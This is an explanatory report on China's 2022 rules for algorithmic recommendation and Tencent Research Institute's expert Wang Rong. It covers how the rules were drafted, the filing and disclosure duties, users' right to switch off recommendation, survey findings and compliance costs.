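# Wang Rong and China's algorithmic recommendation rules (2021–2022)

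## What are the rules, and what has Wang Rong said about them?

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are Chinese rules on the software that selects what people see in apps, search engines and online shops. They have been in force since 1 March 2022. Wang Rong is a senior expert at Tencent Research Institute, Tencent's policy research unit. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and is one of the companies that must follow the Provisions.

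There is little public information about Wang. Digital Watch's *Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023), a report on a session of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum on 12 October 2023, lists Wang as "senior expert from Tencent Research Institute". It does not establish what Wang was doing in 2021, when the first version of the rules appeared. Wang's opinion of the Provisions is unknown, because no article, interview or quoted remark by Wang on them or their draft has come to light.

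Wang's remarks at the 2023 session concerned a different law, the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general data protection statute, in force since 1 November 2021. According to Digital Watch's summary, the law is in line with international standards and covers public bodies as well as companies, and platform companies such as Tencent stand to benefit from its strictness. The summary also mentions Tencent's privacy technologies, including federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its holders. Software wrote the summary from a recording, and Digital Watch does not guarantee its accuracy. According to the forum's raw transcript, IGF's *Open Forum #50 Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023), the host was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that wrote the draft of the Provisions. The Provisions rest partly on the Personal Information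 Protection Law, but they also govern news, prices and working hours, so praise for that law does not carry over to them.

### What the Provisions cover

A recommendation algorithm picks the few items a user sees next from far more material than anyone could look through. In a typical news or video app, the service first logs the user's clicks, pauses, searches and purchases. From this log it builds a profile, often made up of user tags, which are labels such as "football" or "new parent". One program then pulls a few hundred candidates from the whole stock. Another estimates how likely the user is to open, finish or share each candidate, and sorts them by that estimate. Finally, the service applies its own rules to the sorted list, for instance to remove duplicates or move a chosen item to the top.

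Several articles of the Provisions match these stages fairly closely. Article 10 governs user tags. Article 8 limits the goals of the sorting by forbidding models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 14 restricts what providers may do to the final list by forbidding them to manipulate trending lists and search rankings.

The legal term is wider than the ordinary one, though. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate as follows:

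- generative or synthetic, which covers software that produces text, images or sound;
- personalised recommendation, the feed that differs from user to user;
- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics;
- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making, such as the assignment of orders to couriers.

The list ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies", so it is not exhaustive. China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) gives two very different examples: TikTok's video stream and work scheduling at Meituan, a food delivery platform. (The Provisions apply only to services in mainland China, where TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs a sister app, Douyin.) The Provisions treat Meituan's assignment of orders to couriers as a recommendation, though couriers would probably not call it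 one.

### Why the state acted

The CAC is both a state regulator and a Communist Party body, and it also works under the name Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Controlling online content is central to its work, which helps explain why rules about software begin with articles on values.

Algorithms came to the authorities' attention through a conflict over Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. Toutiao's software chose stories for each reader based on that reader's past behaviour. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* in December 2016 that the company did not advocate educating readers. The party treats guidance of public opinion as a duty of the press, so it was a serious problem that millions of people were getting their news from a system that no editor directed. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's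 newspaper, ran three commentaries against news selection by algorithm. That December the CAC's Beijing office made Toutiao stop updating several of its channels for a day. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator permanently closed another ByteDance app, the joke-sharing service Neihan Duanzi. Zhang publicly apologised for having put technology ahead of socialist core values and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

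Articles 6 and 11 of the Provisions make that outcome a general rule. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and actively show content that fits those values on front pages, in trending lists and in pop-up windows. Article 11 also requires a mechanism for manual intervention, which is roughly what Toutiao had lacked.

The second impulse came from journalism. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of couriers at Meituan and its rival Ele.me. The platforms' dispatch software kept shortening the time allowed for a delivery, and riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. The article spread widely, and within days both companies promised riders some extra minutes. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, counts investigative journalism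 among the forces that shaped China's rules on AI, and the courier story is the clearest example. It helps explain why a regulation on internet information covers dispatch algorithms.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gives a more general account. Its *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* explains the legal thinking behind the rules. The reasons it gives for action include black-box algorithms, discrimination, and "information cocoons", meaning feeds so closely fitted to a user's past choices that the user sees little else.

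### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to the note above DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). A CAC office meeting adopted the final version on 16 November. The heads of four agencies signed the order on 31 December, according to the official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022). The rules were published on 4 January 2022, giving companies eight weeks before they took effect.

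Most of the draft survived. The main differences are these:

| Matter | Draft | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | CAC and its local offices (Art. 3) | CAC coordinates; telecommunications, police and market regulators take part (Art. 3) |
| Internal controls | Content review, security checks, data protection and others (Art. 7) | Adds technology ethics review and measures against fraud (Art. 7) |
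| User tags | No unlawful or harmful keywords; no discriminatory or biased tags (Art. 10) | No unlawful or harmful keywords (Art. 10) |
| Removing duplicates and mixing content | A duty (Art. 12) | Encouraged (Art. 12) |
| Online news | No separate article | Licence required; no fabricated news; no news from outlets outside the state's list (Art. 13) |
| Competition | Part of an article on manipulation (Art. 13) | Separate article (Art. 15) |
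| Older users | No article | Services must suit their needs and guard against fraud (Art. 19) |
| Workers under dispatch algorithms | Art. 17 | Art. 20, with more detail |
| Service logs | Kept for at least six months (Art. 23) | Kept "according to the law" (Art. 28) |
| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan (Arts 27, 29) | 10,000–100,000 yuan (Arts 31, 33) |

The change from one agency to four is probably the most important. The CAC drafted the rule to enforce alone, but the final version also bears the names of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the national market regulator. Each of the three has its own statutes, inspectors and penalties. The agencies continued to work together. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide for companies by the lawyer 蔡 (Cai), describes a campaign against abuses of algorithms that the CAC's party office and the same three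 partners ran from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. Its targets included information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, and platforms that pursue profit at the expense of gig workers.

Toner and colleagues count the new Article 15, on competition, among the main changes and connect it with the arrival of the market regulator. The article is new, but Article 13 of the draft already forbade providers to use algorithms for "self-preferencing" (ranking one's own products above those of rivals) and for improper competition. Article 15 is broader, forbidding unreasonable restrictions on other internet services, interference with their normal operation, and monopolistic acts. However, the final text drops the term "self-preferencing", the only one that named a specific practice of large platforms. Whether a platform that favours its own shop in search results breaks Article 15 now depends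 on how an agency reads "monopolistic or improper competition acts".

The penalty for such conduct also changed. The draft set its own small fines for breaking the competition rule, but under Article 32 of the Provisions, agencies handle breaches under other laws. This is riskier for large companies, because fines under those laws can be much larger. In April 2021, the market regulator had fined the e-commerce group Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan under the Anti-Monopoly Law.

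Worker protection was already in the draft, where Article 17 required platforms that dispatch work to set up and improve their algorithms for order allocation, pay, working time, and rewards and penalties, and to fulfil their duty to protect workers' rights and interests. Article 20 of the final text keeps the list of algorithms and is clearer about the rights, naming remuneration, rest and vacation among them. Neither version sets a standard that a courier could cite, such as a minimum delivery time or a limit on hours. Neither provides its own fine for a breach, so agencies must again turn to other legislation.

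Some changes favoured the companies. The final text dropped the ban on discriminatory or biased user tags, and no other article fully replaces it. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other trading conditions, which protects shoppers from being charged more because of their profiles, but it does not cover a feed that shows some groups fewer job advertisements. Removing duplicates and mixing content, the measure most directly aimed at information cocoons, is now encouraged rather than required. The draft also let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed an algorithm had a major influence on their interests. Under Article 17 of the final text, the provider must explain itself and bear liability "according to the law" where such an influence exists, and the user's belief is no longer enough.

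The final Provisions doubled the draft's minimum fine and raised the maximum from 30,000 yuan to 100,000 yuan. The increase probably has more to do with a change in China's general limits on fines than with algorithms. Chinese ministries and agencies may set fines in their own rules only up to a ceiling fixed by the State Council, the country's cabinet. For decades the highest such ceiling was 30,000 yuan. On 15 November 2021, one day before the CAC adopted the Provisions, the State Council issued a notice that raised the general ceiling to 100,000 yuan. The drafters seem to have set the maximum fine as high as they were allowed to both times.

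Even the higher sum, about 16,000 US dollars at the time, is trivial for a company like Tencent, which took in 560 billion yuan in 2021. An agency first issues a warning or public criticism and orders the provider to correct the fault. It imposes the fine only if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, and it then also suspends information updates. For a news or video app, the suspension is a bigger threat than the fine, as Toutiao had found out in 2017.

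The two versions also differ in which breaches can lead to a fine. In the draft, a provider could be fined for neglecting mainstream values on its front page (Article 11), but not for failing to offer users the switch-off right, the option to turn off algorithmic recommendation. In the final text, Article 31 allows fines for breaching the switch-off right, while agencies enforce the front-page duty through other laws. Article 31 also covers algorithm filing, the duty of certain providers to register information about their algorithms with the CAC.

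### Tencent Research Institute

Wang's employer is a research institute within Tencent, and it studies rules that Tencent must obey. When the CAC published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, Tencent was among the firms that had handed over details, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. The people who direct the institute's research also have a part in the company's dealings with government. Its dean, Jason Si, is a Tencent vice president who oversees the group's policy research, including research on platform governance, according to a biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (2026). Its chairman, Leon Guo, is a senior executive whose responsibilities since 2007 have included public policy and legal affairs, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's profile *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*.

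The institute's work still has value because its staff can see how a recommendation system runs in practice, which few outside scholars can, and regulators need that knowledge to write workable rules. But readers should expect the institute to choose its topics and words with Tencent's business in mind.

The institute's 2020 report on "deep synthesis" is the documented case of such words reaching the regulator. In 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao had raised public concern in China about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. The report called the same techniques deep synthesis (深度合成), a term that doesn't suggest fraud and leaves room for commercial uses such as virtual presenters and film dubbing. The CAC then used the term in the title of the synthetic media rules it published in December 2022. Sheehan lists "corporate thought leadership" alongside journalism among the influences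 on China's AI regulation.

A term has limited influence. It can make a technology look like an industry to be managed instead of a danger to be banned, which may well affect what a regulator later writes. It does not show that Tencent obtained lighter duties. The 2022 rules require labels on synthetic material, for example. The term is also absent from the Provisions, where Article 2 refers to "generative or synthetic" algorithms. The 2020 report is evidence about the institute and another regulation, not about Wang's own view of the Provisions.

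## What must platforms disclose about their algorithms, and to whom?

Under the Provisions, the regulator receives a file on the algorithm, the public can read a short summary, and individual users get a notice and, in serious cases, an explanation.

| Recipient | What the provider must supply | Which providers | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and partner agencies | A filing with a self-assessment report; a security assessment under separate rules | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people | 24, 27 |
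| CAC and partner agencies | Records, data and technical help during inspections | All | 28 |
| Public | The service's rules; the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | All | 7, 16 |
| Public | A filing number and a link to the published part of the filing | Those that have filed | 26 |
| Individual user | A clear notice about the algorithmic recommendation in use | All | 16 |
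| Individual user | An explanation, if the algorithm has a major influence on the user's rights and interests | All | 17 |

The duty to help inspectors is the most open-ended of the disclosure duties. Platforms must give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, which could in principle include source code, while algorithm filing requires them to disclose much less.

### Algorithm filing, step by step

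Article 24 applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", as Toner and colleagues translate it. The Provisions do not define the phrase, so companies borrow a definition from the CAC's rules on security assessments. The law firm Guantao's guide *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* quotes this definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular activity. Guantao advises companies to read the definition broadly, since almost any service that supplies information to the public may count.

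The provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service, so the algorithm may already be running when the CAC learns of it. Article 24 requires the provider to submit its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.

The actual form is longer. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article, goes through the CAC's user manual field by field. The form covers the company (registration number, licence, monthly active users) and the product, then the algorithm's version and launch date, a description of up to 200 characters, and whether the input includes biometric or identity data. The manual also has headings for the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks, but doesn't show the pages for them.

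The form also has fields for training data, but sources disagree on whether companies must fill them in. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes them as requiring companies to name every open-source and self-built dataset and its source. Pekingnology found that companies could leave the fields blank. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC may be missing some of the most useful information on the form.

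The company writes the self-assessment report on the algorithm's "security" and uploads it as a file that the public cannot open. Sheehan and Du could not determine from the manual what "security" means, but they suspect that it includes control over public expression, because several registered algorithms exist to find and remove illegal content.

The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, Article 25 requires it to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses the filing and gives the reason. The article provides no other ground for refusal, so an office that objects to what an algorithm does has to rely on another provision.

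The provider must report changes to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. Providers may retrain their recommendation models daily, but this will seldom require them to update a 200-character description.

Under Article 33, a provider that obtains its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material loses the filing and receives a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, it must also suspend information updates and pay a fine in the same range that Article 31 sets for failing to file.

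### What the public can read

The CAC's first list, of August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from 24 companies, used in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-programs, according to *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. Linklaters had expected mostly news and other content services, but the list also covers job advertisements, shopping, food delivery and a speech-to-text tool. Either companies were eager to show compliance, or provincial offices were interpreting "public opinion properties" very broadly.

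*境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022) lists 30 algorithms, one per row, and describes the purpose of each in a sentence or two. Two belong to Tencent. One picks articles and videos for a section of WeChat, based on the user's reading history and the accounts the user follows. The other ranks the headlines in Tencent News. According to its row, it selects "quality" news and orders it through "intervention strategies" (干预策略). Readers cannot tell from this who intervenes or by what criteria.

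The registry's website has a little more on each algorithm, usually a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du give the example of Weibo, a social network, and its list of trending searches. Weibo's description amounts to a formula:

heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

They remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed the description. Nobody could use it to check whether Weibo had manually moved a topic, because it leaves out how the company measures each term.

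Douyin's page, which Pekingnology translates, is better because it describes a measure against information cocoons besides the usual estimating and sorting. According to the page, every batch includes some categories that the user seldom watches, plus a random item. It gives no proportions, so a user cannot tell whether "some" means one video in five or one in a hundred.

The CAC certainly received more than this. Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the companies' submissions were "much more detailed than what was published" and involved business secrets, according to TechCentral's *Tencent, TikTok share details of prized algorithms with Beijing* (2022). The user manual supports the claim about detail, but it is less clear how much secret information the companies disclosed. Zhai also said that the CAC was asking only for basic information for now, and Sheehan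 and Du found no sign that companies had handed over code. Officials might struggle to use more material even if they had it. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors to explain their systems in a meeting with the CAC.

### An example: Meituan's delivery times

Meituan's delivery algorithm is number nine on the August 2022 list. The row has a one-sentence description of its purpose, which is to calculate when an order should arrive and match the order with a rider. It also lists the apps that use the algorithm, including those for riders. The public therefore learns that one registered algorithm sets the deadline and chooses the rider who has to meet it. The row for Ele.me's delivery service at least gives two criteria, a preference for riders who have time to spare and are already heading the same way.

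Meituan had explained far more before the registry existed. In July 2021, seven government agencies urged delivery platforms to relax their deadlines. That September, Meituan published an account of its method, which Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) describes. The company calculates four estimates for each order and uses the longest. One estimate comes from a machine learning model that uses the order's details and local supply and demand. For example, if the four estimates were 28, 33, 35 and 41 minutes, the rider would have 41.

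In November, Meituan described how it assigns orders, as Huanqiu's *进一步落实“算法取中”,美团外卖公开“订单分配”计算规则* (2021) reported. The company measures how well an order fits a rider's route by the extra distance the order adds. Meituan admitted that it has trouble locating riders near elevated roads and inside buildings, and that this can lead to unreasonable assignments.

The row in the list contains none of this. It also leaves out bad weather, what a late delivery costs the rider, and any minimum delivery time. Shanghai's market regulator writes in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026) that the main platforms there allow riders at least 30 minutes for short trips. They follow a 2023 industry document that sets this minimum for distances up to three kilometres. Under a voluntary national standard of December 2025, platforms should assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour. At that speed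 three kilometres take 12 minutes, leaving 18 for the kitchen, the pick-up and the customer's stairs. A courier can use numbers like these to judge whether a deadline is fair.

### Notices and explanations for users

Article 16 requires every provider, whether or not it has to file, to tell users clearly about its use of algorithmic recommendation. Providers must also publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner", which lets them choose the format.

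The map app Amap discloses its algorithms on a standard page, *高德算法原理说明*. The page lists each algorithm's principle, mechanism and purpose, and the parts of the app it affects. The entry on personalised content includes the filing number and the menu path for turning personalisation off. Users can learn from it that Amap infers the preferences of groups from device and log data and then shows matching content, but not which group Amap has put them in.

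The explanation required by Article 17 concerns a particular effect on a user, but the Provisions do not define the "major influence" that triggers it or set a deadline for providing it. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law similarly lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, finds Article 24 too general and abstract to settle the key questions.

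One of those questions is what counts as an explanation. An distinguishes transparency centred on the model from transparency centred on the user. For a courier who keeps losing orders, a model-centred explanation might list the model's inputs and their weights. A user-centred one might be a single sentence explaining that the last order went to someone else because it would have added two kilometres to the courier's route. The courier could dispute that reason, but would get little from the weights. Article 17 does not specify which kind is required, so a provider can probably satisfy it with a general text much like its public notice.

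On 21 January 2022, soon after the Provisions came out, Tencent Research Institute published *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022). It presents Tencent's report on explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand why a model produced a given result. According to the title, the report covers the ideas and practice behind opening the algorithmic black box. This is the institute's position, and there are no known remarks by Wang on filing, notices or transparency.

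The Provisions require platforms to describe their algorithms in general terms but only encourage them to clarify their ranking rules. Articles 16 and 17 are binding, and Article 31 allows fines for breaching them. Article 12 encourages providers to make their rules for search, ranking and push notifications more transparent and understandable. A shopping app must therefore disclose that it ranks products by, for instance, sales and clicks, but it need not explain why one seller ranks above another. Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write their own standards, and the Internet Society of China issued one, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms.

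### How useful is filing?

The argument for algorithm filing is that the state knew little about these algorithms before. Sheehan and Du argue that the CAC can use even a skeletal record of the country's influential algorithms to find gaps in its knowledge and as a basis for further demands. Filing places little burden on companies, since they can launch first and file afterwards.

Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, supports filing but thinks the current system is badly defined. Liu first complains that Chinese scholars cannot agree on what a filing is in law. Some regard it as a licence, without which a product may not enter the market. Others regard it as official confirmation of the provider's status, and a third group as a notification that the authority must accept if the papers are in order. Liu prefers a fourth view, that filing is a factual act in which the state collects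 information without changing anyone's rights. The classification matters because, if filing were a licence, a company could point to state approval when its algorithm caused harm, whereas a notification leaves the risk with the company.

The text of the Provisions counts heavily against the view that filing is a licence. Article 24 gives providers 10 working days to file after a service starts, and a licence that comes after launch makes little sense. Liu also says that filing is not a licence, but cites Articles 24 and 25 when recommending strict review and "hard approval" before launch. That recommendation conflicts with the timing in Article 24 and would turn filing into a licence.

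The complaints about content and publicity are stronger. The template contains the same general questions for a parenting app as for a national news feed, and requires no extra detail for riskier algorithms. Companies also largely decide what the public sees of a filing, as the Weibo and Meituan entries show, because the Provisions do not list the items they must release.

### The trade-secret objection

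Companies have a serious reason to withhold details of their recommendation algorithms, which may be their main advantage over rivals. The Bloomberg report noted that Meta and Google have successfully argued in the United States that their algorithms are business secrets. Liu warns that forced publication could leak core technology and that companies will respond by filing incomplete information.

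Article 29 of the Provisions requires officials to keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn during assessments and inspections. But it sets no penalty, and Articles 31 to 33 punish only providers, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law. Liu proposes a list of information exempt from publication, covering state secrets, business secrets and personal privacy. Liu would also let companies use algorithms they developed themselves without filing or disclosure, provided the algorithms are explainable. That exemption looks far too wide, because the largest platforms generally build their own.

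Shen Weiwei, in *算法透明原则的迷思*, argues that algorithmic transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and would rather hold companies to account after harm occurs. An responds to such scepticism that transparency also has value in itself, because it restrains the power of those who run algorithms and protects human dignity. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024), in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, say that complete transparency is unrealistic, so the law should require a limited amount suited to each setting.

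Meituan's example supports the middle position. The company told the public that it uses the longest of four delivery-time estimates, a rule that riders can understand, without releasing any code. Companies have good reason to keep a model's weights as a trade secret, but secrecy is a poor reason for many public filings to contain so little information.

### From recommendation to generative AI

The registry soon covered more than recommendation algorithms. The rules on deep synthesis, in force since 10 January 2023, extended filing to synthetic media and to companies that supply the technology behind another firm's service, as Sheehan describes. The search company Baidu therefore has one filing for its consumer chatbot and another for the version it sells to businesses. Liu counted 940 deep synthesis filings by April 2024. Article 17 of the July 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers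 of services that can sway opinion to follow the filing procedure in the Provisions.

Under the written rules, a chatbot files in the same way as a video feed, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that practice is very different. The article, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It describes ordinary filing as largely a formality, but generative AI open to the public must also go through a second CAC registration before launch. The company submits its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials accounts so that they can try the model. The officials may send the model back for adjustment several times. By August 2024, 190 models had passed.

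Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about registration. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many AI firms merely had to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators were treating registration more like a licence. Sheehan's description is the better fit for public generative AI, where officials can withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Recommendation algorithms remain under the lighter procedure.

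### Beijing's 2025 order and the registry in 2026

In August 2025, Beijing's municipal internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) lists Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi as the first batch. The regulator collected the disclosures in a section of its WeChat account, where people can compare them.

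The order repeats almost exactly what Article 16 had required since March 2022. The regulator presumably thought the existing notices gave too little detail or were too hard to find. Some companies had already begun to publish more in 2025, after a campaign against algorithm abuses started in November 2024. Douyin publicly explained its algorithm in April, and Weibo promised to add short explanatory labels to trending terms, according to the *Securities Times* report *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025).

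The algorithm filing requirement was still in force in 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a national CAC campaign that began that April and targeted missing filings, among other things. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report AI-related violations.

For delivery, ride-hailing and similar services, the CAC has moved from asking platforms how their algorithms work to specifying what the algorithms may not do. In February 2026 it told platforms to start a trial of a "negative list" of algorithms, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) reports that the companies had finished a first round of self-inspections and corrections by May. Meituan announced 13 measures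 that month. According to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026), they include more transparency about recommendation and dispatch, and consultation with riders on the rules.

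## What can users switch off, and what do the rules cost platforms?

Article 17 of the Provisions requires every provider to offer users either recommendations that ignore their personal traits or "a convenient option to turn off algorithmic recommendation services", according to the translation in Xiong Jie (2022), *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Providers must also let users select or delete the tags used to target them.

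Read literally, the word "or" lets the provider choose which of the two options to offer, so a video app can comply by adding a feed that is the same for everyone. If the app offers a full switch-off and a user chooses it, the app must stop the recommendation service immediately.

Users already had some of these rights under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect four months before the Provisions. Companies that use automated decisions to push information or market products to people must offer an option that does not rely on personal traits, or a convenient way to refuse. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) note in *算法悖论与制度因应* that the convenient way to refuse was an addition to an older rule in the E-Commerce Law.

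The Provisions add the tag function and the duty to stop at once. They also cover more kinds of software, because their definition of algorithmic recommendation includes rankings, search and dispatch. Read literally, they would let a courier who counts as a user turn off the dispatch algorithm and then get no orders, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

In Digital Policy Alert's translation, Article 31 of the Provisions imposes fines only where no other law punishes the breach. Because the two laws overlap, a platform that gives users no way to refuse could be punished under the Personal Information Protection Law, whose heaviest fine is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

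In a commentary on the Provisions, translated by CSIS, the legal scholar Wang Ying (not Wang Rong) points out that user tags differ from personal information, so it is uncertain how the statutory right to delete personal information would apply to them. A service infers a tag such as "new parent" from a log of clicks and searches. If the user deletes the tag but the log stays, the software may assign the same tag again the next day, which Article 17 does not forbid.

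No remark by Wang Rong on the switch-off right, user tags or the cost of compliance has come to light.

### One user in a video app

Suppose someone watches football clips and, since having a child, videos about getting babies to sleep. The app has tagged this user "football" and "new parent". The user finds the switch and turns personalisation off.

The app must now stop using the tags and viewing history to choose and order videos. It does not have to stop recording what the user watches, because Article 17 regulates recommendation, while data collection falls under the Personal Information Protection Law. If the user turns personalisation back on a month later, the app may have more data about them than before. The two tags stay in the profile until the user deletes them separately.

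Some ranking has to remain, since the app holds millions of videos and shows one at a time. Even "newest first" is a ranking, and Article 2 counts ranking as algorithmic recommendation. Switching off everything but search would leave little more than a search box, and Article 2 covers search too. Apps label the switch something like "turn off personalised recommendations", and the feed then relies on signals that are the same for everyone, such as popularity, freshness and editors' picks. Platforms must still show content with mainstream values on front pages, so a user who leaves the personal feed may see more of what the platform and the state want everyone to see.

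The text leaves a good deal open:

- whether a user's city, age or list of followed accounts is a "personal characteristic";
- whether one switch must cover both videos and advertisements;
- how many taps still count as "convenient";
- whether the app may keep asking the user to turn personalisation back on;
- how good the unpersonalised feed has to be.

### Hidden switches and thin feeds

The last of these gaps showed up almost immediately. Xiong, an IT professional, tested the switches in the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao for an article that the news outlet Guancha published the day after the Provisions took effect. Even as a specialist, Xiong took a fair amount of time to find the switches in several major apps. Two weeks later, Li (2022) also complained in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, a *China Daily* opinion piece, that most apps had buried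 the switch deep in their privacy and advertising settings.

On Zhihu, the switch worked, but by Xiong's rough count the main page then received no more than three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept reappearing, and several times the first page showed the same item twice. Nothing from the site's hot list, its most visited content, ever appeared there.

Xiong suspects a deliberate "slowdown", meant to make users regret their choice. One person's count on one app cannot establish that, and a hastily built fallback feed would have looked much the same in its first weeks. But the missing hot list is harder to excuse, because a list of what is popular needs no personal data and Zhihu already had one.

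Xiong proposes reversing the default, so that platforms may personalise only after the user has expressly agreed. The proposal follows European data protection law, which Xiong credits with forcing websites to ask openly before they store cookies.

### What users said in December 2021

Whether the default matters depends on what users want and what they bother to do. Xu, a law scholar, and Cheng, an economist, surveyed users in December 2021, after the Personal Information Protection Law took effect but before the Provisions did. They sent 15 million questionnaires through a survey website and the payment app Alipay, and received 6,941 valid replies. The questionnaire had 27 questions on respondents' knowledge of algorithms, their opinions, the rights they wanted and what they did, plus a few on background details such as age, education and income.

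| Respondents who... | Share |
|---|---|
| think companies' algorithms may harm users' interests | 79% |
| think personalised recommendation invades their privacy | 60% |
| are unsure or do not know whether companies use algorithms | 56% |
| know nothing of the relevant laws | 31% |
| want everyone to get the same advertisements | 7% |
| want to turn off product recommendations based on traits such as sex, location and browsing history | 29% |
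| say they turn off personalised recommendation to avoid harm | over 45% |
| find that recommendation gives them rich information or saves time | 40% |

Xu and Cheng call the mismatch between these worries and people's behavior the "algorithm paradox", after the better-known privacy paradox, in which people who say they care about privacy give their data away. One explanation they consider is that users may decide that the convenience is worth the risk. Another is that companies may steer users with default settings, obscure language and forced registration, helped by human failings such as a preference for immediate benefits.

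These explanations lead to different policies. Low use of the switch is no cause for concern if users have weighed the risks and benefits, but it is a reason to move the switch or change the default if platforms steer them. The survey cannot separate the two explanations because it asked people what they do and did not observe them. The paradox is also milder than its name suggests, since people can consistently believe that algorithms carry risks and still prefer advertisements for things they might buy.

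The sample may also be unrepresentative. Fewer than one in 2,000 questionnaires produced a valid reply, and 67 per cent of respondents were men. Xu and Cheng argue that a low response rate does not by itself bias the results, and that they wanted people with real experience of algorithms anyway. But people with strong feelings about algorithms are probably more likely to answer 27 questions about them, so the share who say they turn personalisation off may well be too high.

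Respondents with more education were more likely to say that they turn personalisation off. Because users have to find a setting to do this, the right to turn it off will tend to benefit those who know the setting exists. Among respondents who understood what companies use algorithms for, 76 per cent were worried about harm, compared with 82 per cent of the rest.

### What compliance costs

No public estimate of the Provisions' cost to platforms has come to light, either for a single company or for the industry. Before the rules took effect, Huld (2021) predicted in a consultancy article, *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, that they would have a major impact on social media, e-commerce and news platforms if the state enforced them as intended, with more oversight and "significant technical adjustments".

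The off switch itself probably cost platforms little. The final rules came out on 4 January 2022, and Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat offered a switch by mid-March, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). Some apps, including WeChat and Meituan, also listed the personal information they collect and where they share it. No company seems to have published what this work cost, and the Personal Information Protection Law would have required some of it anyway.

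Redesigning the ranking could cost far more. Xiong explains why by comparing two kinds of model. A linear regression gives each fact about a user a weight and adds up the results, so an auditor can see which facts mattered. A deep neural network passes the facts through many layers of calculation and often predicts better, but even its engineers may not know why it made a particular prediction. By Xiong's account, platforms hold thousands or tens of thousands of facts about an ordinary user, and a simple model cannot make full use of them. A company that switched to models it can explain might therefore make worse recommendations and earn less.

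Xiong hopes the Provisions will push companies in that direction, but they only encourage providers to make their ranking rules easier to explain. The ban on models that lead users into addiction is stronger, since it could stop a platform from optimising for viewing time. There is no public figure for the cost of either kind of redesign.

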